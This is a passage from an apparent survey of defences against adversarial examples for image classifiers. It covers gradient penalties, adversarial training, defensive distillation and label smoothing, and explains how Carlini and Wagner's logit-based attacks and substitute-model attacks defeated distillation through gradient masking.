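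| Training | Average change needed, MNIST | Average change needed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Capped units | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The full defence increased the change an attack needed by 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, and nearly all of this came from the noise. Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed that their defence would make attacks visible, but Carlini and Wagner found the altered images no easier to detect by eye than those made for an undefended network. In the one-step test, the defence had appeared to more than double the change needed. Part of the gap between these results may come from the rebuilt networks, but a crude search also overshoots, and can do so by more on one network than on another.

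### Penalising the gradient of the loss

A classifier with ten classes has ten rows in its Jacobian, but its loss is a single number for each example. One pass of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, therefore gives the slope of the loss with respect to every input feature. Penalising this gradient also targets the quantity that gradient attacks use.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived such penalties by seeking parameters that minimise the worst loss within a given distance, the attacker's budget, of each training example. Finding that worst loss exactly is hard, so they used a linear approximation to the loss near each example. The worst increase in loss is then the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, so the penalty depends on the attacker's budget, as it does for linear classifiers.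 They mainly tested a budget on Euclidean distance, which leads to a penalty on the gradient's Euclidean norm.

In practice, they shifted each training input in the worst direction and trained on the result, which roughly doubled the training time. This improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, with a maxout network's test error on MNIST falling from 0.94% to 0.78%. They tested robustness only with Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalty reduced the maxout network's error on MNIST from 2.42% to 1.29% but hardly helped on CIFAR-10, where the error went from 16.88% to 16.80%. Random noise seldom produces the changes an attacker would choose, so these tests are little evidence of how well the penalty prevents evasion.

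Shifting the inputs avoids the need to differentiate twice. Training with an explicit gradient penalty requires this because one must compute how the input gradient changes with each parameter. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) attributes earlier work's use of approximations, such as the layer-by-layer penalty, to this difficulty, and gives an exact algorithm for the full gradient.

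Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a method for this from the early 1990s called double backpropagation. Training minimises

L + λ · ‖∇ₓL‖₂².

A first backward pass computes the input gradient ∇ₓL. The program squares the gradient's entries and sums them, then runs a second backward pass through the whole calculation, including the first backward pass, to find how each parameter affects the penalty. In the reported experiments, each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training, while one-step adversarial training took closer to three times as long. However, networks trained with the gradient penalty may need more batches to converge.

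Ross and Doshi-Velez tested convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers and images of letters. The penalised networks were generally the most accurate against fast gradient sign examples made for other networks with large budgets. Adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget used in their training. The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples made with their own gradients, and these examples fooled all the other networks equally well. Ross and Doshi-Velez had chosen λ by accuracy on transferred examples, so their selection favoured resistance to transfer.

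They argue that accuracy understates the benefit, because the altered images sometimes come to resemble the wrong class. An image that really looks like its target class is not an adversarial example. In a pilot study, 11 people labelled digits that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. People agreed with that answer for 16.4% of the MNIST digits made against a network with a variant of the penalty, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. On house numbers, the shares were 46.3% and 40.0%. However, most of the altered MNIST digits still did not look like their targets, and the study was too small to establish the difference firmly.

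### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The link between the two defences follows from the straight-line approximation behind the fast gradient sign method. Under a max-norm budget of ε, the method's change δ raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁.

Training on the resulting examples thus approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an average of the ordinary and attacked losses. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that weighting the two losses equally halves the penalty to (ε/2) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁.

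Adversarial training gets this effect without differentiating twice. It treats the shift δ as fixed and computes the parameter gradient at the shifted input. To first order, the difference between the parameter gradients at x + δ and at x equals the term that a second differentiation would give. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) also interprets the penalty on the average gradient norm as the regulariser implied by one-step adversarial training. It distinguishes this from a penalty on the largest gradient norm, which would target the Lipschitz constant.

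To check how closely the correspondence holds, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step adversarial training, each at many strengths, and attacked them with projected gradient descent. At equal strength, penalties and one-step adversarial training gave almost the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy. All the methods, including the seven-step version, had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 of 255 colour levels. A straight-line approximation is most likely to hold over such a short distance.

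Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also refine the earlier point that a linear score becomes easier to shift as the number of features grows. Standard initialisation methods make each weight smaller when a network has more inputs, so the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs rather than in direct proportion. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels on each side multiplies the number of pixels by 64, so the predicted norm rises eightfold. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, this square-root growth persisted after training, although strong adversarial training eventually removed it.

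The experiments exposed a weakness of any penalty that acts only at training examples. As training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Continuing to train after the training loss had stopped falling could still improve test accuracy, but it severely reduced robustness. Outside the training set, the gradients seemed to return towards the large values they had before training.

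### Where the straight-line approximation fails

The loss gradient can be tiny even close to a decision boundary. For example, a one-feature classifier might have score 100x, label an input positive when the score is above zero, and have the loss log(1 + e^(−100x)) on a positive example. At x = 0.1, the classifier is so confident that the slope of the loss is only about −0.0045. By the straight-line formula, lowering x by 0.11 should raise the loss by only about 0.0005, but it takes x across the boundary to −0.01, where the loss is about 1.3. A gradient penalty at x = 0.1 would be tiny despite this increase, whereas one-step adversarial training with ε = 0.11 would train on the loss at −0.01.

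One-step adversarial training has a different weakness. If the loss curves sharply, the gradient at x may point away from the worst change within the budget. Training can then lower the loss at the one point the attack reaches while the network still misclassifies nearby points. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) that researchers once thought this training made networks robust to white-box attacks, until others showed that it relied on gradient masking.

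Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, put the missing ingredient into a formula. Let m be the margin at a correctly labelled input, g the gradient of the lead of the correct class over the best other class, and ω(ε) the largest error that the straight-line approximation can make over changes of size up to ε. The label cannot change within ε if

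ε · ‖g‖\* + ω(ε) ≤ m.

With a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 2 and ε = 0.1, the linear part uses up 0.2 of the margin. The label is safe if curvature can add at most another 0.3, but the guarantee fails if it can add 0.9, even though the gradient is the same. A gradient penalty controls the gradient norm but not the margin or the curvature.

Penalties on curvature predate adversarial examples. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) describes one intended to produce smoother functions rather than to resist attacks. The paper shows that evaluating a Jacobian penalty at a slightly noisy input, instead of at the training point, also penalises the second derivatives on average, without the training program having to compute them.

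Finlay and Oberman's method likewise controls curvature indirectly. They first compute the direction d in which the loss rises fastest. Then they take a short step of length h along it and penalise

((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)².

For a very small h, this is the squared length of the gradient. For a larger h, it also includes any curvature along the step. The program treats d as fixed, so it needs only two ordinary backward passes. On CIFAR-10 networks, this ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation. With h = 0.01, however, the step is short. In the version for max-norm attacks, it moves each of an image's 3,072 values by only about 0.0002, while the largest attacks tested moved each value by about 0.03. The penalty can therefore miss a sharp rise in the loss beyond the step.

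Multi-step adversarial training deals with curvature by running a short projected gradient search for each batch and updating the parameters using the inputs where the search ends. The search follows bends in the loss that a single step would miss, but each extra step requires another backward pass. Silva and Najafirad (2020) point out in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* that the method still offers no guarantee, because the search finds only a lower bound on the worst loss.

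### Penalties compared with adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman compared their penalty with seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Projected gradient descent was usually the most effective, but for a significant share of the images another attack found a smaller one. The boundary attack uses no gradients, so masked gradients could not stop it. None of the four attacks was tailored to the penalty, but together they were a much harder test than the one-step attacks used in the earlier studies.

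| Training | Error on unaltered images | Error at ε = 2/255 | Error at ε = 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 hours |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 hours |
| Strong penalty (λ = 1) | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 hours |

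A strong penalty reduced the network's failures at 8/255 from almost every image to fewer than three in five. Gradient masking alone could not easily explain such a gain against this set of attacks.

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five percentage points better than their best models. That is roughly the gap at 8/255 between the strong penalty and adversarial training at the smaller budget, 2/255. Adversarial training at the larger budget led the strong penalty by 12.7 points, but that network made far more errors on unaltered images. The network trained at 2/255 had lower error rates than the strongly penalised one on all three measures, so the penalty's only advantage over it was that training took half as long.

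The gap between penalised and adversarially trained networks was small for small attacks and widened for larger ones. At a budget of 2/255, the best penalised network was within two points of the best adversarially trained one. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that the methods were nearly equivalent at a still smaller budget. Curvature matters more over longer distances, and multi-step training has the advantage of searching that far from the input.

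When attacks were measured by straight-line distance, fooling the network trained with the strong penalty took an average change of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. But the adversarially trained network had been trained against max-norm attacks, and the penalised network mislabelled 20.3% of unaltered images, four points more than the adversarially trained one. With the weak penalty, the average change needed was 0.63 and the error on unaltered images was 8.0%. Adversarial training at 2/255 did better on both measures, with 0.66 and 6.2%, even though it also used max-norm attacks.

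The shorter training time mattered most on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where multi-step adversarial training took too long for Finlay and Oberman to run at the time. They trained a penalised network in 34 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary network. They counted an error only when the correct class was not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The strong penalty reduced the error at 2/255 from 90.2% to 52.8% but raised the error on unaltered images from 6.9% to 10.3%. At 8/255, the penalised network's error was still 95.9%.

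Finlay and Oberman also used their formula to estimate how many images were safe from any attack. Nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a large network, so they estimated it from samples. For the strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimate implied an error of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but the four attacks together produced an error of 58.7%. A small gradient and a sampled estimate of the curvature therefore could not certify that an input was safe.

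## Defensive distillation and softened labels

Defensive distillation changes the training labels rather than adding a term to the loss, as gradient penalties do. The network learns from another network's probabilities instead of a single correct answer for each example. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* as a way to smooth a network without changing its architecture, slowing its predictions or losing much accuracy. They ruled out double backpropagation because it slows training and limits sensitivity only very near the training examples.

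Distillation was already used to compress networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had trained small networks on the probabilities that large ones produced, and the small networks were about as accurate as the large ones. Papernot and colleagues wanted resistance to attack rather than compression, so they kept both networks the same size.

### Training the same network twice

The method relies on the softmax, the last step of most neural classifiers, which turns the logits (the raw class scores) into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_N and a temperature T, the probability of class i is

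Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ/T).

Ordinary networks use a temperature of T = 1, which turns logits of 6, 4 and 0 into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At T = 20, the same logits give 38%, 34% and 28%. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but never changes their order.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
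2. Run this network on the training examples at the same temperature and replace each label with the probabilities it outputs. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the new network to classify.

The defender trains two networks instead of one, but predictions take no longer than before.

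### Why soft labels and a high temperature might help

The argument for soft labels is partly that ordinary labels make a network overconfident. The cross-entropy loss for one example is −Σ Yᵢ log Fᵢ, where Yᵢ is the label's entry for class i. An ordinary label has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so training pushes the correct class towards a probability of 1 and the others towards 0, even when the example is ambiguous. Papernot and colleagues imagine a badly written 7 that a network rates as 60% likely to be a 7 and 40% likely to be a 1. A soft label records this resemblance, and they expected a second network trained on such labels to fit individual examples less tightly.

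The loss on soft labels is smallest when the second network reproduces the first one's probabilities exactly. A perfect copy would have the same decision boundary and therefore the same adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that real training uses a finite number of examples and only approximates the best solution, so the two networks differ in practice. For the defence to work, that difference would still have to make the second network more robust.

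Papernot et al. use a theorem from learning theory to argue that distillation improves generalisation. A learning method generalises if it comes close to minimising the training loss and is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the loss on any input. They argue that distillation is stable because, at a suitable temperature, replacing one example hardly changes the soft labels. They concede that they did not strictly prove that the distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. Very high temperatures make soft labels similar only by making them all nearly uniform, and similar labels do not guarantee that the second round of training is stable. The theorem also concerns the average loss on inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, whereas an attacker chooses inputs that this source would rarely produce.

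The other part of the argument concerns the Jacobian. Differentiating the softmax gives the slope of class i's probability with respect to input feature j:

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ/T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ).

Papernot and colleagues conclude that raising T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian if the logits stay fixed, because each entry has a factor of 1/T and T also divides the logits inside the probabilities.

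Raising the softmax temperature T makes the class probabilities less sensitive to the input once T is large compared with the gaps between the logits, but not in general. With two classes, the slope of the probabilities is p(1 − p)/T times the slope of the gap between the logits, where p is the probability of one class. If the gap is 1, raising T from 1 to 10 reduces the multiplier from about 0.20 to 0.025. If the gap is 10, the same change raises the multiplier from about 0.00005 to 0.02, because at T = 1 the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that they hardly change with the input.

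The return to temperature 1 is a larger difficulty because, by the same formula, lowering T from 100 to 1 removes the division by 100 that was supposed to reduce the sensitivity. Papernot and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature encodes the lower sensitivity in the weights, which don't change when T is lowered, but they say this needs further formal analysis. Changing the temperature of a trained network doesn't move its decision boundaries, so any real protection has to come from the weights. However, the calculation holds the logits fixed, while training can make them larger and so cancel the division by T.

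### The original tests

Papernot and colleagues tested nine-layer convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without distillation, these classified 99.51% and 80.95% of the test images correctly.

The attack was a saliency-map method that Papernot and several of the same colleagues had developed earlier. It computes the Jacobian, ranks the input features by how much changing them should push the network towards a chosen wrong class, and sets the top-ranked ones to a fixed high value. It repeats these steps until the network gives the chosen class. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, it makes large changes to few features.

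The attack stopped if it had changed more than 112 features, on the grounds that people or an anomaly detector would notice larger changes. This limit was 14.3% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit and 3.6% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. For each network, Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, 900 attempts in all. They repeated this for networks distilled at different temperatures, always classifying at temperature 1.

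| Distillation temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At T = 100, the attack succeeded on about 4 of the 900 targets on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement had occurred by T = 20 on MNIST and T = 40 on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the probabilities becoming almost uniform. On CIFAR-10, the largest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, where a uniform distribution over ten classes would give 0.10.

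The results at T = 1 are evidence against the idea that information about similar classes provides the protection. The CIFAR-10 network's probabilities were already fairly soft at that temperature, yet when they were used for distillation, the attack succeeded slightly more often than it did without distillation. Distillation reduced the attack's success only at higher temperatures.

Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At temperature T = 20, accuracy was 99.05% on MNIST, about half a point lower than before distillation, and 81.39% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than before. Across all temperatures, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 points on MNIST and less than 1.37 points on CIFAR-10.

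The distilled networks also became more confident, although the method was meant to discourage overconfidence. Papernot and colleagues averaged the probability of the predicted class over the CIFAR-10 test images, counting wrong predictions as zero. This average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, so the network gave its correct predictions an average probability of about 99.6%. Papernot and colleagues presented the increase in confidence as a further advantage.

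*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* interpreted measurements of the network's Jacobian as evidence that distillation had smoothed the network around the data. Without distillation, the average size of the Jacobian's entries exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With distillation at temperature T = 100, it exceeded 0.001 for only 172. The number of images for which it was below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 to 7,908. Later work showed that the attack had failed mainly because the gradients had vanished.

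Papernot and colleagues define a network's robustness as the average size of the smallest input change that alters its predicted class. They could not search every possible change, so they estimated robustness from the number of features that the saliency-map attack altered across the whole test set. On MNIST, this estimate rose from 1.55% of the features without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20 and 14.08% in their best reported result. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.57%.

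The MNIST figure is hard to interpret because the attack's limit was 14.3%. An average of 14.08% is about what one would expect if nearly every search reached the limit and failed. The smallest successful change might have been much larger, or much smaller but not among the changes this attack tried.

A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) repeated the MNIST experiment with the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.3, the attack fooled the ordinary network on 88.03% of attempts. They attacked each distilled network with all 10,000 test digits, and at T = 100 the success rate was below 1.5%.

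Smaller gradients alone cannot explain this result, because the attack uses only their signs. Either the distilled network classified inputs near most digits correctly, or its gradients no longer gave the attack a usable direction. The success rate would be low in both cases.

### Label smoothing as a cheaper substitute

Label smoothing softens the labels by a fixed formula, without a first network to supply the probabilities. With K classes and a smoothing factor α between 0 and 1, each entry of the label becomes

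(1 − α) · yᵢ + α/K.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. Practitioners already used it to improve accuracy on new data. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) credit David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow, in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, with first using it as a replacement for defensive distillation that needs little computation.

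Its effect on the logits is easy to calculate. Let Mᵢ be the lead of the correct class's logit over that of class i. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show that the loss on a smoothed label is

log(1 + Σ exp(−Mᵢ)) + (α/K) · Σ Mᵢ,

where both sums run over the wrong classes. The logarithm is the ordinary loss, which always falls as the leads grow. The added term rises with them, so the total is smallest at a finite lead. With ten classes, the best lead is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, for α = 0.1, and only about 0.75 for α = 0.9. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, prove that other ways of moving probability to the wrong classes also amount to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on gaps between logits.

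Label smoothing directly reduces the margin by which the correct class leads the others, so it can help only if the margin's input gradient shrinks by a larger factor. Shafahi and colleagues compared these two effects on MNIST by dividing the margin by the L1 norm of its input gradient, which estimates the max-norm change needed to reach the decision boundary. Label smoothing reduced the gradient, but it reduced the margin by a slightly larger factor, so the estimated distance to the boundary fell slightly.

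Label smoothing looked far more effective against one-step attacks. In Fu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, it raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 0% to 99.03%. But Shafahi and colleagues found that a network trained with α = 0.2 had 0% accuracy against a 40-step projected gradient attack with a max-norm limit of 0.3. Papernot and colleagues had also tried soft labels, assigning 0.9 to the correct digit and 0.01 to each of the others, and their saliency-map attack still succeeded 86% of the time.

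Goibert and Dohmatob make the best case for label smoothing. They tested four versions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, and each resisted attacks better than ordinary training did. Label smoothing added no training time, while adversarial training with a three-step attack took at least three times as long. But some gains were small. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best accuracy against the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.05 was 16%, and guessing would give 10%. Goibert and Dohmatob also note that in two set-ups they ran too few iterations of Carlini and Wagner's minimum-change attack, and that more iterations "would have broken the models".

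More steps are not always enough to expose the weakness. Fu and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.9, the value that had done best against a 20-step attack, and compared it with an adversarially trained one at a max-norm budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy with label smoothing | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 67.17% | 56.88% |
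| Projected gradient, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| Projected gradient, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| 18 restarts, varying the target class | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| 100 steps with automatic step sizes | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| 20 restarts from varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

In the first four rows, label smoothing looks better than adversarial training and takes far less computation. But the smoothed network's accuracy rose when the attack took more, smaller steps, which should have made its search more precise. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger steps help an attack escape a misleading direction. Attacks that restarted from well-chosen points found a misclassified image almost every time, so such images were within the budget even when the other attacks missed them. The adversarially trained network lost only about three points between the 10-step attack and the strongest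 one.

Label smoothing is a better defence when combined with Gaussian noise during training. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests on MNIST, networks trained with noise alone had at most about 14% accuracy against the 40-step attack, and those trained with label smoothing alone had 0%. Networks trained with both, using α = 0.95 and two million training steps, reached 83.60%, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the noise extends the smaller gradients to inputs that do not resemble the training images.

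On CIFAR-10, label smoothing combined with noise seemed to match adversarial training, but the comparison depended on the attack. One network trained this way had 53.93% accuracy against a 20-step attack that maximised the cross-entropy loss, but 40.68% against one that used the gap between the logits. The adversarially trained network scored about 46% against both. Shafahi and colleagues also tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly. With noise, it gave 52.30% accuracy against a 20-step attack but 40.94% against a 1,000-step one, and they acknowledge that adversarial training did better against the longer attack.

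Softened labels are now often added to adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a typical version, in which the network learns to match both the true label and a teacher network's probabilities at temperature T, on inputs that an attack has altered. The paper credits such labels with improving robustness and reducing the overfitting that adversarial training often causes. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds uniform smoothing inadequate for training examples that are hard to learn, and proposes smoothing each label in proportion to the example's difficulty.

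The amount of softening also matters. *DeepTrust* (2025) mixed the labels for an Android malware detector with the predictions of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Giving the forest a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 improved detection of altered malware, but high weights worsened it because the labels then reflected the forest's predictions more than the true classes.

### Testing a defence with attacks that ignore it

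In the experiments on defensive distillation, two existing attacks, run without being adapted to the defence, rarely succeeded against a distilled network within their budgets. A second round of training would therefore have given a defender much better protection against attackers who used only those two attacks.

Papernot and colleagues argued more broadly that existing attacks were approximately optimal whatever the target, and that even if an attacker knew about the distillation, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". But both attacks use the network's gradients to choose their changes, and distillation was designed to shrink those gradients. The defence therefore interfered with the attacks used to test it, much as flat scores had stalled Biggio and colleagues' plain attack on neural networks.

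All the attacks that Papernot and colleagues report used the gradients of the network under attack to alter the images. A test that avoided the distilled network's gradients would have been more informative. For example, they could have prepared adversarial examples on the undistilled network and submitted them to the distilled one. They knew that such examples often transfer between networks, and cited this to justify giving the attacker full access to the network.

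They could also have raised the limit of 112 features to see whether the attack eventually succeeded. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so a search that still fails must be faulty. Shafahi and colleagues ran this check on their own networks, and accuracy fell to zero as expected. Passing the check rules out only a complete failure of the search, since an attack can succeed when large changes are allowed and still miss errors that small changes would cause.

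Without such tests, an attack success rate of 0.45% could not show whether the network had almost no adversarial examples within the budget or nearly as many as before. Later attacks showed that distillation had not removed them. By November 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) were themselves describing it, in *SoK*, as a form of gradient masking.

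## How defensive distillation was broken

Training at a high temperature T makes a network's logits larger, because the softmax divides them by T before the loss is computed. A distilled network therefore needs logits T times as large to produce the same probabilities as an ordinary network. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these large logits.

Suppose a two-class network trained at temperature 100 assigns probabilities of 95% and 5% to an input. The larger probability is 19 times the smaller, so the logits must differ by 100 · ln 19, or about 294. At temperature 1, the same difference makes the smaller probability about 10⁻¹²⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero.

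The gradient then vanishes as well. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is that class's probability minus its label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. If the stored probabilities exactly equal the labels, both derivatives are zero, and so is the input gradient that backpropagation computes from them. This can happen even when the network was fairly unsure during training, because a logit gap of about 103 is enough, and at T = 100 that gap corresponds to a probability of only 74%.

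The decision boundary stays where it was. The margin m and the slope L of the logits both grow a hundredfold, so the safe distance m/L does not change.

Papernot and colleagues mistook the vanishing gradients they measured for smoothness. They calculated in 32-bit precision, which represents numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ only crudely, so rounding had probably produced many of the 7,908 average gradients they found below 10⁻⁴⁰. They reported that distillation had reduced gradients by factors of more than 10³⁰. But the network's probabilities still had to change from almost 0 to almost 1 somewhere between a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck. A function that is so flat around the data must be steep elsewhere, as tanh(50x) is near x = 0.

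### Attacks that work from the logits

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence by slightly changing the saliency-map attack that Papernot and colleagues had used to test it. They divided the distilled network's logits by its training temperature before computing the gradient. This leaves the labels unchanged but brings the probabilities back into a range where they respond to the input. In the two-class example, the multiplier p(1 − p)/T is about 0.0005 with the division (T = 100) and about 10⁻¹²⁸ without it (T = 1).

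They also simplified the choice of pixels. The original attack ranks pairs of pixels by multiplying their effect on the target class by their effect on the other classes. Carlini and Wagner instead change the single pixel p with the largest value of

2 · ∂Fₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xₚ,

where F holds the probabilities after the division and t is the target class. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the sum is zero, and the rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

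The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The distilled network therefore looked slightly easier to fool, although Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

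Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went on to build attacks that do not use the probabilities at all. To make a network give image x the label t, their straight-line-distance attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), 0),

where Z holds the logits. The second term is positive until the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others, and then it is zero. The attack tries different values of c to find the smallest one that succeeds, since a larger value would make the search care too little about the size of the change.

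The logits guide this search well because they change steadily. Carlini and Wagner followed straight paths from images to their adversarial examples and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. A probability stays nearly flat for much of such a path and then rises suddenly. For one objective based on probabilities, the gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger.

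Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to two other measures of change. To alter as few pixels as possible, they ran it repeatedly, each time restoring the pixel whose change contributed least and excluding it from later runs. To limit the largest change to any pixel, they penalised only changes above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each success.

All three attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and distillation at T = 100:

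| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Straight-line distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest single change | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". This fits the MNIST results, where the changes grew by 12% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, however, the straight-line distance grew by 82% and the largest single change by 77%, so distillation may have moved the boundary somewhat further from the images. It was still a weak defence, since the attack never failed and the largest single change on CIFAR-10 was only 0.023, or about 6 of 255 colour levels.

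The temperature did not account for any benefit of defensive distillation, at least on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each with the saliency-map attack and their own new attack. The saliency-map attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance that the new attack had to move an input hardly varied with temperature, with a correlation of −0.05.

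The failure of one older attack is harder to explain. One version of the saliency-map attack already used logits, yet it also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner point out that this attack treats all logits as equally important, so it may reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the pixel also raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15. They argue that distillation makes this problem worse by making the logits larger. But multiplying every logit by the same number would not change the ranking of pixels, so their explanation works only if distillation also changed the relative sizes of the logits.

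The fast gradient sign method also continued to fail after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. This failure is weak evidence that distillation adds security, because the method is weak against ordinary networks too. With a random target class, it succeeded on only 42% of MNIST images against an undistilled network, even with a search for the best step size.

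### Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on a different model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and others show how to do this when the attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels. The attacker labels a small set of inputs with the target model and trains a substitute on them. They then create new inputs by shifting the existing ones in directions taken from the substitute's Jacobian, label these with the target too, and retrain the substitute. In the basic version, each round doubles the number of inputs. Finally, the attacker makes adversarial examples for the substitute and submits them to the target.

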